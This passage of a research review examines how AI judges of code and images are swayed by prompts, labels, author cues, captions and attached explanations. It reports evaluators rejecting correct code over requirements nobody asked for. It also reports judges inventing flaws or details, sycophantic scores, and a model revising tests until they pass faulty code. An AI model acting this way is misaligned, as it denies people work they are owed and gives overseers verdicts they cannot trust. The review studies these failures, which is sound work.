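| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 / 26 | 1 / 34 | 1 / 36 | 7 / 59 | 7 / 56 | 5 / 62 |
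| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 / 57 | 7 / 87 | 6 / 84 | 4 / 75 | 0 / 92 | 2 / 88 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 7 / 36 | 15 / 31 | 5 / 49 | 5 / 61 | 7 / 48 | 4 / 74 |

Even with the shortest prompt, every model rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs in both collections. The models accepted faulty programs much less often. This error was more common on QuixBugs, where Mistral accepted 40% of the faulty programs, but that collection has only 40 tasks.

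GPT-4o's verdicts changed most with the prompt. On HumanEval, its false rejections rose from 26% to 73% when it also had to supply a reason and a fix, while its false acceptances fell from four programs to none. Its accuracy dropped from 86% to 63%. In signal detection terms, GPT-4o mainly adopted a stricter criterion. With the usual correction for zero counts, the criterion c rises from about 0.6 to 1.7, while sensitivity, d′, falls from about 2.6 to 2.1. The fall in d′ is uncertain because it depends heavily on those four programs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MBPP, d′ is 1.29 with both the shortest and the longest prompt, while c rises slightly.

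A developer might still prefer the stricter reviewer if faulty code is dangerous. On MBPP, GPT-4o made up to 19 fewer false acceptances with the longest prompt, but 267 more false rejections. If correct and faulty programs are equally common, that prompt is worthwhile only when accepting a faulty program does at least 14 times as much harm as rejecting a correct one.

The other models responded less consistently. Mistral became more lenient when asked for a reason, and Gemini hardly changed. Jin and Chen also report a second set of results for the longest prompt, which differs from the first by up to ten percentage points on these two collections. Gemini's false rejection rate on HumanEval, for example, was 34% in one set and 25% in the other. The small changes in the table may therefore well be noise, but the changes for GPT-4o and Llama are too large to be noise.

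#### Why asking for a reason made models stricter

The prompts asked for the verdict first, and a language model writes its answer in order, so writing the explanations can't have led the models to find faults. The instruction to explain and repair the code must have influenced the models when they read it, before they gave a verdict.

Jin and Chen think that such instructions push models towards finding fault. Under the longest prompt, a model had to give an explanation and a fix only if it answered "no", which could easily imply that a good reviewer finds something to repair. A few of GPT-4o's answers fit this account. In the rare cases where its explanation contradicted its verdict, it had nearly always rejected a program that the explanation described as correct. Gemini tended to do the reverse, accepting programs while listing their supposed defects.

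Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct programs.

| Reason given | Share | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 48.2% | Called the method wrong, often with no example that anyone could check |
| Added requirement | 14.1% | Failed the program for breaking a rule that the request did not contain |
| Boundary error | 13.2% | Claimed a mistake at the edge of a range, such as "less than" for "at most" |
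| Misread requirement | 11.7% | Overlooked or misunderstood part of the request |

Complaints about style or speed were uncommon. In an invented example of an added requirement, a user asks for a function that averages a list of numbers, and the reviewer fails it because it doesn't check whether the list contains a word. A careful programmer might add that check, but the user didn't ask for it. By adding a requirement, this reviewer does the opposite of Tom, who loosened the request until the program met it.

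The boundary errors suggest how this can happen. Programmers often make mistakes at the edges of ranges, so a reviewer has good reason to look there. The reviewer errs by assuming that this program contains such a mistake because the mistake is common. In Nickerson's terms, the reviewer has considered how likely such code is if the program is faulty, but not how likely it is if the program is correct.

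Some of the rejections may be fair, because MBPP requirements are often only a sentence long and the program counted as correct may follow just one reasonable interpretation. Jin and Chen acknowledge this ambiguity, which could help explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 59% of the correct MBPP programs but only 26% of those in HumanEval. But ambiguity can't explain why GPT-4o rejected many more of the same programs when it had to offer a fix.

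A correct rejection doesn't prove that the model identified the fault either. When models given the longest prompt correctly rejected faulty HumanEval programs, their explanations included the right type of bug in only 44% to 65% of cases. They described the symptom correctly over 96% of the time, but that is easy because "it returns the wrong output" is true of most faulty programs.

These results show that an evaluator that knows the request can be far too strict, and that telling it to look harder for faults may make this worse. They don't show whether knowing the request made the models stricter or more lenient, because the models always saw it. Most of the models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones probably make fewer errors on tasks this small.

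### Who wrote it, and what did the scanner find?

In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether pieces of code contained a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. They changed only the sentence or two that introduced the code, and for each cue they compared a reassuring version with an alarming one.

| Cue | Reassuring version | Alarming version | Average shift |
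|---|---|---|---|
| Framing of the task | Recognising safe code prevents needless delays | Missing a flaw can lead to a security breach | 33.2% |
| Earlier verdict | An automated analysis marked the code safe | An automated analysis marked the code vulnerable | 23.5% |
| Author's standing | A principal security engineer wrote it | A newly hired junior developer wrote it | 18.4% |

The table gives one wording of each cue, but the researchers used two, and the averages cover both. The shifts are relative to the detection rate with a neutral introduction. Suppose a model catches 60% of vulnerabilities with the neutral introduction, 50% with the reassuring one and 70% with the alarming one. The gap between the reassuring and alarming versions is 20 percentage points, and dividing it by 60 gives a shift of 33%.

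Framing moved all eight models in the expected direction, but the other cues sometimes had the opposite effect. GPT-5.2's detection rate for C and C++ vulnerabilities was about 9 percentage points lower when the introduction said that an analysis had marked the code vulnerable than when it said "safe". Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught nearly the same number of vulnerabilities whether the stated author was a security engineer or a junior developer, but they were not all the same ones. It caught 12 only when the stated author was the junior developer and 15 only when it was the engineer.

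#### Willingness and skill

To test whether the cues made models better at spotting vulnerabilities, the researchers used 435 vulnerable C and C++ functions, each with a harmless counterpart. Across all the models and cues, each extra point in vulnerabilities caught came with 0.99 extra points in false alarms. Precision, the share of flagged functions that really were vulnerable, stayed between 0.49 and 0.55.

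Shahriar and colleagues conclude that the cues changed how willing a model was to flag code but rarely improved its ability to tell vulnerable code from safe code. The figures support this, but a precision of about 0.5 also means that the models had very little of this ability for the cues to reduce. Half the functions were vulnerable, so flagging at random would have given the same precision. The safe version is normally the same function after a repair, and the two can be very hard to tell apart. The cues might lower d′ more on code that models can judge well.

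The cues also had a larger effect when the evidence was harder to interpret. Some vulnerabilities have a recognisable pattern, such as writing past the end of a block of memory, while others require the reader to follow the program's state, for example to notice that it uses memory it has already released. Changing the author changed the detection rate by about 17 points for vulnerabilities that require this reasoning and about 9 points for those with a recognisable pattern.

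#### Instructions as cues

The reviewer's own instructions had some of the largest effects. Compared with a neutral prompt, asking a model to "identify potential violations of secure coding guidelines" raised the share of vulnerabilities it caught by about 16 percentage points, while asking it to verify that the code followed such guidelines lowered the share by about 4. The two prompts concern the same standard but suggest different answers, much as a request for a fix suggests that something is broken.

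The remark about needless delays lowered detection by about 25 points, while the warning about a breach made almost no difference. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that models looking for vulnerabilities already account for the danger of missing one, whereas the harm from a delay gives them a new reason to call code safe.

Some of these shifts could be reasonable. A scanner's or an expert's verdict can be good evidence, and a manager who complains about delays may want fewer false alarms. We would expect an evaluator who takes such information into account to change its criterion, so the step-for-step rise in false alarms does not by itself prove bias.

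Shahriar and colleagues reply that using the information sensibly would mean inspecting the code more closely, which would turn up nothing in harmless code. They also examined nine vulnerable functions that GPT-5.2 flagged only when the introduction named the security engineer as the author. The model's explanation identified the real flaw in two cases, was partly right in two, and was plainly wrong in five. Nine cases is a small sample, and the model had only ten words for each explanation, but inventing a flaw is hard to defend as a sensible use of the author's name.

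### Labels and comments

In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) had a judge choose the better of two answers to a programming task, one correct and one faulty. They attached a note to the first answer and another, usually less flattering, to the second. They ran each comparison in both orders, so the favourable note sometimes accompanied the correct answer and sometimes the faulty one. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small model specialised in code, when the task was to write a program.

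| Note on the first answer | Accuracy when the first is correct | Accuracy when the second is correct | How often the judge chose the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 44% | 58% |
| Made by the well-known model AlphaCode2 | 66% | 39% | 64% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 78% | 24% | 77% |
| A refined revision | 87% | 17% | 85% |
| Confident and constructive in tone | 93% | 8% | 92% |

The last column follows from the other two if both orders produced the same number of verdicts. The judge chose the program labeled "refined" whether or not it was correct, so someone who saw only the first column of results would wrongly conclude that the label makes the judge much more accurate.

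This judge was right on only about 53% of the comparisons without a note, so it had little besides the note to guide its choice. Qwen3-4B was right on about 71%, and the "refined" label raised how often it chose the first answer only from about 46% to 56%, though it often failed to return a verdict in the required form. Zhao and colleagues also tested a GPT model, but to save money they reported only the cases in which the favourable note accompanied the correct answer. The "refined" label raised its accuracy from 80% to 89%, but we can't tell from these cases alone whether it judged better or just followed the label.

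In an earlier paper, *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) changed superficial features of the programs themselves. They had six models, all now old, judge 2,000 correct and faulty programs in five programming languages. Replacing the variable names with random 24-letter strings usually made the models more lenient, even though it makes a program harder for people to read. Adding the comment "correct code" usually had the same effect.

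They also added code comments that misdescribed the task, though the judge still had the real request. Their results for GPT-4o and Java programs are below.

| Added comment | Correct programs accepted | Faulty programs accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 36.7% | 1.44 | −0.38 |
| "Correct code" | 91.8% | 49.0% | 1.42 | −0.68 |
| A wrong description of the task | 59.8% | 21.5% | 1.04 | 0.27 |

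The boast lowered the criterion, making verdicts more lenient, but didn't change discriminability (d′). The wrong description made GPT-4o stricter and also worse at telling correct programs from faulty ones. The same calculation gives a lower d′ for C++, Python and JavaScript. Perhaps the model used the comment as a guide to what the code does, or judged the code partly against the wrong task. A human reviewer might also be suspicious of such comments, and they are a fault in their own right, but they don't change what the program returns.

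#### Changing the request itself

Adding a misleading comment to a program is similar to swapping the request, but the comment also introduces a contradiction. A cleaner test would change only the request and leave the program untouched. For example, a function that returns the largest number in a list is correct if the user asked for the maximum and wrong if the user asked for the last item. A judge should pass it under the first request and fail it under the second, and running the code against test cases can establish both verdicts.

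Hiding the request is harder with code, because whether a program is correct depends on what the user asked for. A judge that hasn't seen the request could still predict what the program will return for a given input. Suppose the user wanted the program to return 3. If the judge predicted 3 when it saw the request and 5 when it didn't, the request changed how it read the code. If it predicted 5 both times but still passed the program when it saw the request, the problem was in how it applied the standard.

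Jin and Chen, Moon and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Shahriar and colleagues tested how instructions, labels and comments change verdicts on code, but not how knowing the request changes them. The first three groups always gave the judge the real request. In Shahriar and colleagues' security reviews, there was no user's request, and the judge was asked only whether the code was safe.

### Tests that copy the program

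A reviewer can write a test instead of judging code by eye, but the test needs an expected answer. Myers's rule was to write that answer down before running the program. Language models often write it after reading the program. Among 20 model-based methods of writing expected answers in the survey *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025), 75% put the program in the prompt, and only 30% included a specification.

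Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, gave four models correct and deliberately damaged code from 24 Java projects. The models' test oracles, which decide the expected answer, mostly followed what the code did, including its mistakes. Descriptive names improved the models' performance by up to 15%, presumably because a name such as "rejectsEmptyList" includes a little of the request.

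Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured the consequences in three large Python projects. Regression tests record how a program behaves now, so that developers notice if a later change breaks it. The researchers took 145 past changes to the projects and planted small faults that the existing tests missed. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests from the old code and the faulty new code, without giving it the correct version. They then ran each test on both the faulty and the correct code.

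| Result of the test | SciPy | Qiskit | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the faulty code and fails the correct code | 16.9% | 8.4% | 16.9% |
| Fails the faulty code and passes the correct code | 2.6% | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Passes both | 64.6% | 69.5% | 41.4% |
| Fails both | 15.9% | 19.7% | 37.0% |

The tests in the top row pass only if the fault is present. In SciPy, for instance, one planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call to the function produced an error. The model wrote a test that required the error. A developer who later repaired the function would see that test fail and might well conclude that the repair was wrong. Despite later changes to the project, between 83% and 91% of such tests still required their fault at the end of the period studied.

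The model's reading of the code is only part of the cause. Haiku had up to six attempts to produce a test that passed on the code it saw. A test that exposed the fault would fail at first, and the model would then revise it, quite possibly until it passed on the faulty code. Existing tools go further and discard any test that still fails. Charoosaei and colleagues kept these tests for their count, which is the only reason the second row contains anything. Tests can end up matching the fault even if nobody expects the program to be correct, because the procedure is built on that assumption.

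The planted faults were also simple and artificial, and the researchers kept only those that a model could detect when it also saw the correct code, so real faults may give different proportions. Charoosaei and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, in which writing tests from faulty code lowered fault detection from 25% to about 14%.

One way to keep a model from copying the program is to hide the program from it. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026), five models wrote expected answers from a plain-language requirement alone, without the program or any examples. Their answers agreed more closely with the requirement than with the faulty program. However, the experiment covered only ten bugs, and the researchers wrote each requirement by comparing the faulty code with its repair. Each requirement therefore described exactly the behaviour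 in dispute, which ordinary requests seldom do.

Copying the program's behaviour into a test isn't confirmation bias in Nickerson's sense, because a model that has seen only faulty code may have no information about what the user wanted. But the next reviewer may mistake the passing test for independent evidence that the code is right, when the test was derived from that code.

### How programmers test and review

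In *Analyses of Factors Related to Positive Test Bias in Software Testing* (1994), Laura Leventhal, Barbee Teasley and Diane Rohlman found that human testers with a specification mostly tried the kinds of input the program was meant to handle and neglected the rest. This bias was weaker among more expert testers and when the specification was more complete, which suggests that knowing more of the request can make a tester less one-sided.

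In *A Controlled Experiment on Time Pressure and Confirmation Bias in Functional Software Testing* (2019), Iflaah Salman, Burak Turhan and Sira Vegas found a similar habit among 42 graduate students who designed tests from a written specification. The students produced significantly more tests of behaviour the specification described than tests that went beyond it. Time pressure had no clear effect on this, although the researchers had expected it to make the habit worse.

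Klayman and Ha's argument about positive testing implies that a tester who follows the request isn't necessarily testing badly. But testers use the request to decide where to look, and they may assume that cases it leaves out, such as an empty file or a date that doesn't exist, don't need checking.

Earlier comments can also direct a reviewer's attention, sometimes usefully. In *Primers or Reminders?* (2020), Davide Spadini, Gül Çalıklı and Alberto Bacchelli had 85 developers review a change to a program, and showed some of them a previous reviewer's comment about a bug. Developers who saw a comment about a kind of bug that reviewers don't normally look for were more likely to find another of the same kind, but the comment made no difference if it was about a kind they would have checked for anyway. The researchers found no sign that the comments made people miss other kinds of bug.

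This result is much more encouraging than the one for agentic judges that read a false verdict from an expert. But the developers saw a true comment that named a particular fault, so they could check it against the code and then look for more faults. The experiment doesn't show how they would have responded to a confident remark that the code was fine.

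## How does knowing the request change the grading of images?

An evaluator can usually tell whether a program does what the user asked by running it, but has to look at a picture to judge whether it shows a sleeping fox. What the evaluator has read beforehand may change what they see. Researchers have varied the titles, captions and explanations that accompany pictures, but these experiments give only indirect evidence about requests, because a request also tells the evaluator what the picture has to show.

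### Titles for abstract pictures

Turpin, Walker and colleagues (2019), in *Bullshit makes the art grow profounder*, tested whether an unrelated title changes people's opinion of a picture. They made 142 abstract images on websites whose drawing tools behave almost at random, and took titles from another website that strings together words common in the art world. In the first study, 200 students rated how profound each image was, from 1 to 5. Each image had a 50% chance of appearing with a title. Later studies added plain titles, such as *Canvas 8*, and real abstract art from the Museum of Modern Art in New York.

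| Study and images | Profound-sounding title | Plain title | No title |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, computer-made (200 students) | 2.60 | | 2.31 |
| Second study, computer-made (218 students) | 2.68 | 2.33 | 2.30 |
| Third study, computer-made (200 students) | 2.34 | 2.06 | 2.05 |
| Third study, artists' work (same students) | 2.99 | 2.70 | 2.76 |

The difference between a profound-sounding title and no title was 0.43 standard deviations in the first study and 0.55 in the second, which psychologists would call medium-sized. Because titles were assigned to images at random, the titles must have caused the difference. Plain titles made no clear difference, so just having a title wasn't enough.

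It is less clear whether the students found more meaning in the picture or gave it credit for an impressive title. In the second study, they rated the titles alone, giving the profound-sounding ones 3.49 and the plain ones 1.77. A profound-sounding title raised a picture's rating from 2.30 by about a third of the distance to 3.49. If plain titles had carried the same weight, pictures with them would have been rated about 2.13, but they were rated 2.33. Simple averaging of the picture and title ratings therefore doesn't explain the result, though students may have counted a title only when it impressed them.

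Profundity also has no right answer, whereas most people would agree on whether a picture looks like a fox. Turpin and colleagues deliberately discarded eight titles that named something specific, such as *Crying Boy in a Corner*, and nine artworks that resembled people, animals or household objects. Most requests do name something specific, so the study doesn't show whether reading "crying boy" makes someone see one in a picture. The earlier research they cite has the same limit. It found that titles make abstract art seem more meaningful (Russell and Milne, 1997) and make people like hard-to-interpret pictures more (Landau and colleagues, 2006).

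A direct test would show the same picture to three groups. One would read the real request (for a fox), one would read nothing, and one would read a different request that the picture might also satisfy, such as "a hot dog in a bun". Each person would say what the picture shows and then grade it. If the first group reported a fox and the third a sausage, the request would have changed what they saw. If both reported an orange oval and still gave it a passing grade, the request would have changed only how strictly they graded. The title experiments compare people who read something with people who read nothing, but participants give only a grade.

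### Where the wording enters a model's score

Developers commonly use three methods to ask a vision-language model whether a picture matches a request. The wording can suggest the answer at a different point in each method.

The simplest grading method is a direct rating, in which the judge receives the request and the picture and scores the match, for example from 1 to 10. The judge already knows from the request everything the picture should contain. If the request was for a fox, the judge may look only for something that could pass as one.

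A second method breaks the request into yes-or-no questions and scores the picture by the share that get a "yes". For the fox picture, these might be "Is there a fox?", "Is the fox asleep?", "Is the fox in a log?" and "Is the log hollow?" The answers show the developer which part of the request failed. But each question names what the picture is supposed to show, and the second assumes there is a fox. A judge that sees no fox may still say that the log is hollow, so a picture of a hot dog could score one out of four. A judge that accepts the oval as a fox will probably give it four. Vision-language models also tend to answer "yes" regardless of the picture. For this reason, *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) left yes-or-no questions out of its counting test.

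In the third method, the judge sees two pictures made for the same request and chooses the better one. If the word "fox" makes both pictures look slightly more like foxes, the effect cancels out and the same picture wins as would have won without the word. It won't cancel out if one picture is easier to reinterpret than the other. For example, a judge who reads "fox" may see one in a vague oval but not in a clearly drawn dog. A comparison also produces a winner even when both pictures are bad.

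#### How many errors each method misses

In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) planted errors in pictures to find out how often judges notice them. They took 750 requests from existing tests of image generators and had a model draw a picture for each. The model then edited each picture to introduce a fault, for example by making a red ball blue or turning a shadow towards the light. People checked the edits, threw out faults that were too obvious, and set aside edits that did not contradict the request.

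With plain direct rating, the four judges gave the faulty picture the same score as the original 46% to 55% of the time. They had the most trouble with pictures that broke the laws of physics or common sense, and the least with visually inconsistent scenes, such as realistic people in a flat cartoon. The results below are for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which generally missed the fewest faults in pictures. They include a variant in which the judge assesses several listed qualities separately, and a method in which it scores a picture against a known good one.

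| Method | Response that counts | After a faulty edit | After a harmless edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating | Score changes | 54% | 45% |
| Direct rating on listed qualities | A relevant score changes | 67% | 57% |
| Comparison | Prefers the original (faulty edit) or either picture (harmless edit) | 69% | 73% |
| Comparison on listed qualities | As above | 82% | 86% |
| Rating against a good picture | Gives less than full marks | 78% | 70% |

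The last column makes direct rating look even worse. Gemini's score changed after 54% of the faulty edits but also after 45% of the harmless ones, so much of the apparent detection may be ordinary variation. Listing the qualities raised the rate by 13 points for faulty edits and 11 for harmless ones. The similar increases suggest that listing them did more to make scores change in general than to help Gemini find faults. Part of the increase is automatic, because with several scores there are more chances for at least one to change.

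Khan and colleagues conclude that comparing two pictures is the most reliable method. Gemini's choices were far from random when one picture had a fault. But it also preferred one of two equally good pictures most of the time, so a developer can't tell from its preference alone whether the losing picture has a fault.

These miss rates are for subtle faults, and judges would presumably do better on a typical bad picture. Some judges may have overlooked the blue ball because they had just read "red ball", and others because they don't see colours reliably. The experiment can't separate these causes because the judges always had the request.

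### When an answer comes with a reason

Cai and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of words, because they changed only the text that accompanied an answer. This is the experiment in which plausible explanations lowered the criterion, c, by about 0.4. Each judge saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and rated the answer on a scale from "definitely incorrect" to "definitely correct". The 180 questions covered medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models invent details. The proposed answer was wrong for 96 questions and right for 84.

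GPT-5.4 mini wrote three kinds of explanation for each answer: a plain justification, the reasoning it had produced along with the answer, and an argument built on any of 41 persuasion techniques, including threats. The averages for the 14 judges are below.

| What came with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% | |
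| A plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | −0.39 |
| The model's reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% | −0.45 |
| Deliberate persuasion | 29.9% | 12.6% | −0.39 |

Rejections of right answers fell by nearly as much as rejections of wrong ones, and discriminability (d′) did not clearly change. Explanations written to persuade worked no better than plain justifications. When an explanation was attached, judges accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" without one.

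Cai and colleagues also tested whether the mere presence of an explanation made judges more likely to accept an answer. They attached empty text that sounded like an explanation but contained no information about the picture, and the judges became very slightly stricter, with c rising by 0.08. Explanations written for other pictures made all 14 judges stricter and raised c by 0.95 on average. An explanation therefore seems to make judges more likely to accept an answer only when it supports that particular answer. The empty text is the better evidence for this, because an explanation about the wrong picture is itself a reason for suspicion. Cai and colleagues say only that the controls suggest a role for such support.

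The averages also hide large differences between judges. With explanations, the eight open models rejected wrong answers about 20 percentage points less often, and four of the six commercial models did so 4 to 13 points less often. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected them more often, though Luna rejected them less often in a second experiment with different pictures.

That second experiment used questions about objects in photographs, and one version added a red box around the object named in the proposed answer. Twelve judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers when the answers came with no explanation, 57.5% when they came with a plain justification, and 50.3% when they came with both the justification and the box. The box accurately marked a real object, but that object was the wrong answer to the question.

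This experiment tests the effect of explanations, which are arguments that an answer is right, rather than requests, which only describe what the user wanted. The nearest thing to a request here is the proposed answer without an explanation, which gives the judge something to look for but no reason to believe it. Every judge saw the proposed answer in every condition, so any expectation it created is already included in the first row, where judges accepted nearly 58% of the wrong answers.

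### False captions and invented details

A caption resembles a request more closely, because it says what a picture shows without arguing for it. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) had eight vision-language models (VLMs) describe charts from scientific papers. They altered some captions to include two or three plausible but false claims. They also asked questions with false premises, such as how the results compared with a benchmark line that wasn't there.

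The models differed widely. On a scale from 0 (going along with the false text) to 1 (resisting it), Phi-4 Multimodal scored 0.05 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.91. GPT-5.2 described charts about as well with a false caption as with the true one. But when the researchers blurred a label beyond recovery and asked the models to read it, GPT-5.2 made something up 96% of the time, while Gemini answered that it couldn't tell in 71% of such cases. In one chart, GPT-5.2 replaced the blurred label "Academic Funding" with "Customer Support", a category that appeared nowhere in the figure.

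So a model that ignores false text may still invent details to fill a gap. Suppose the request for the fox picture says "asleep" and the drawing is too rough to show whether the eyes are closed. The judge should report that it can't tell, but it might fill the gap with "asleep" from the request. Oamen and colleagues tested models that describe figures, so their results don't show how often a grader would do this.

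#### High scores with few reasons

Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *SycoPhantasy*, did test graders that had the full request. They took 173,810 descriptions of fantasy characters, most of them 150 to 250 words long, and had an image model paint a portrait from each. Six small open models then scored how well the portrait matched the description, from 0 to 100, and gave reasons. The researchers measured how far each score outran its reasons with the formula

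B = S − R⁺ + R⁻

where S is the score divided by 100, R⁺ is the share of the description's details that the reasons mention as present, and R⁻ is the share they mention as missing. Distinctive details count for more. A judge that gives 90 points while mentioning a fifth of the details, all as present, has B = 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. Shah and colleagues call a verdict sycophantic if the score is at least 70 and the reasons confirm less than 30% of the details, unless the reasons mostly copy the description. Between 6.0% and 22.3% of each model's verdicts met this definition, and the smallest model had the highest rate.

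The formula never uses the picture. It would label a judge that checked every detail but mentioned only three as sycophantic, and it could label a judge that rephrased the description without looking at the portrait as honest. Two people checked 10,000 of the classifications for the researchers and agreed with each other 92% of the time. However, each saw the description, the score and the reasons before saying whether they agreed with the formula's label, so they knew the expected result. The materials the researchers list for them do not include the portrait.

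Qwen2-VL gave the portraits an average raw score of 83, with a standard deviation of only 6, although nobody had sorted them for quality. MiniCPM-V-4.5 gave the same portraits an average of 56. At least one of these judges must be badly wrong about how well the portraits match their descriptions, and Qwen2-VL can't have scored good portraits much higher than bad ones.

### Cues around an edited picture

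Some judges assess edits instead of new pictures. They see the original, an instruction such as "make the car red", and the result. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, Huang, Song and Chen (2026) tested five multimodal models (MLLMs) as judges of 1,196 edits, with and without 13 cues that were not supposed to affect the quality of the edit. The judges rated each edit from 1 to 10 on how well it followed the instruction, how well it was done, and how well it preserved the rest of the picture.

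Huang and colleagues first measured how much the ratings varied when nothing else changed, a step many studies of cues skip. Gemini 3.5 Flash's ratings shifted by about 1.3 to 1.5 points when the researchers repeated the same question. Without this comparison, almost any cue would have seemed to influence the ratings.

An invented claim that most other evaluators liked the edit raised all three ratings from all five judges. In a separate test, the judges chose between two edits that people had already compared. Every judge agreed with people less often when the claim favoured the edit people had rejected, and more often when it favoured the one they preferred. A judge can therefore agree with people more often without assessing the pictures any better.

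The order of the pictures mattered even more in these comparisons. Swapping the two edits reversed 60.9% of Qwen3.5-Plus's choices, while asking again in the same order reversed 10.5%.

The finding on stickers is harder to interpret. A small sticker, covering at most 4% of the picture, changed ratings more than adjusting the brightness or colour of the whole image did. Huang and colleagues count this as bias because the sticker left the requested edit intact. But a judge that compares the result with the original will detect the unrequested sticker and can't determine that an experimenter added it, so a lower mark for how well the rest of the picture was preserved is reasonable. The invented majority and the reversed order are better evidence of bias, because neither changes a picture.

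### Can a judge pay too little attention to the request?

Judges may also ignore what they were asked. *VisionQ* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this with 309 questions from computer vision papers, where researchers often show the outputs of several methods side by side and say which is best in some named respect, such as sharpness or completeness. For each question, a judge saw the outputs without the methods' names and had to pick the best in that respect. The original researchers' choice counted as the right answer.

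Those authors nearly always picked their own method, so their choices are not ground truth. Two independent raters answered a sample of the questions. On the 88 that both raters decided, they agreed with the authors 63% and 68% of the time, compared with about 33% expected by chance.

Vu and colleagues then changed what six of the judges received. In one version they replaced the question with "Which output is better overall?" In two others they kept the question but replaced the pictures, one with blank tiles and the other with the pictures from another question. Chance is 32.2% throughout.

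| Judge | Normal question | Named quality removed | Blank tiles | Another question's pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 63.8% | 31.1% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 61.2% | 52.4% | 30.4% | 26.9% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 58.6% | 55.3% | 27.8% | 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 56.0% | 51.8% | 26.9% | 30.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 53.7% | 52.1% | 30.1% | 31.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 45.6% | 39.5% | 29.8% | 33.0% |

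All six judges performed at about chance without the right pictures, so they had been looking at the pictures. Removing the name of the quality they were asked to judge lowered their performance by only 2 to 9 points. The judges seem to have mostly chosen the output they liked best, whatever the question was.

A judge could also follow the question and still give the same answer to both versions, because a paper's own method is often better in several ways at once, and the sharpest output may also be the best overall. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that, to rule this out, they would need sets of pictures in which different qualities favour different outputs. Suppose one picture shows a beautifully painted fox that is awake, and another shows a crudely painted fox that is asleep. A judge should choose the first when asked which is better painted, and the second when asked which shows a sleeping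 fox. If it chooses the first both times, it is ignoring the question.

Most judges named a winner even when the tiles were blank. Only two ever declined to answer, and they did so on no more than 8.7% of the questions.

### Does the judge see badly, or expect too much?

A judge may pass a bad picture because it cannot see the fault, or because it relied on what it expected even though it could have seen the fault. A vision-language model with sharper perception would solve the first problem but not necessarily the second.

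A popular way to study this is to alter pictures of familiar things. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, for example, added a third leg to birds and a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, then asked five leading models of early 2025 to count such features. The models were right about every unaltered picture but only 17% of the altered ones, and about 76% of their answers on altered pictures matched what prior knowledge would suggest. Writing the subject's name on the picture lowered accuracy by another 2 to 6 points.

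Alzahrani and colleagues have since tested 16 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in the number of some part, such as a rabbit's ears. The models answered 91.6% of the questions correctly for the normal pictures and 49.5% for the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, though they saw each picture for only a few seconds. Models have probably improved since 2025, but we can't tell by how much because the two tests used different pictures and questions. Alzahrani and colleagues switched off the models' long reasoning for the main test and did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

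When the models were wrong about an altered picture, they gave the normal number 77% of the time. Alzahrani and colleagues argue that models that couldn't count would make more varied mistakes. This isn't quite right, because anyone who can't see a rabbit's ears clearly will do best to guess two. Poor perception can therefore produce the same wrong answers as strong expectations.

Their further experiments distinguish the two better. In one, they blurred everything except the parts to be counted. This gave the models no extra detail about the ears but made the rabbit harder to recognise, and accuracy on altered pictures rose by 4.3 points. In another, they changed the internal workings of the open models so that the parts to be counted had more influence on the answer. Accuracy rose by 3.3 points, though this figure is generous because they chose the best of 12 settings for each model.

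Neither change supplied new visual information, so the models must have had some evidence they weren't using. But these gains are small compared with the 42-point fall. Expectation may account for much more of the fall, since an ear can still reveal a rabbit when the rest is blurred. The experiments don't rule out that poor perception causes a large part of it.

The expectation in this test came mainly from the picture. When the researchers replaced "parrot" with "animal" in the questions, accuracy hardly changed, presumably because the models could recognise the parrot. A request may likewise add little when a picture is easy to recognise. The orange oval is different because, without the request, a grader has no particular reason to think of a fox.

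Models also overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones. They gave the normal number for 64% to 67% of the pictures with a part removed, and for 22% to 36% of those with a part added. A judge would then be more likely to pass a fox with three legs than one with five.

Cai and colleagues' experiment separates perception from expectation most clearly in a set of 70 easy questions. The judges first answered the questions and were right 93% of the time on average. They then judged deliberately wrong answers to the same questions and rejected 84% of them when no explanation was given. The gap may mean that just seeing a proposed answer led some judges to accept it. That is about as close as this experiment comes to measuring the effect of a request. The gap could also arise because answering a question and judging an answer are different tasks.

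When given persuasive explanations, the judges rejected only 77% of the same wrong answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rejection rate fell by 6 points, even though it had answered all of these questions correctly on its own. It could evidently perceive the necessary details in all 70 pictures, so poor perception can't explain why it accepted more wrong answers when they came with an argument.

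## What does an evaluator need to be shown?

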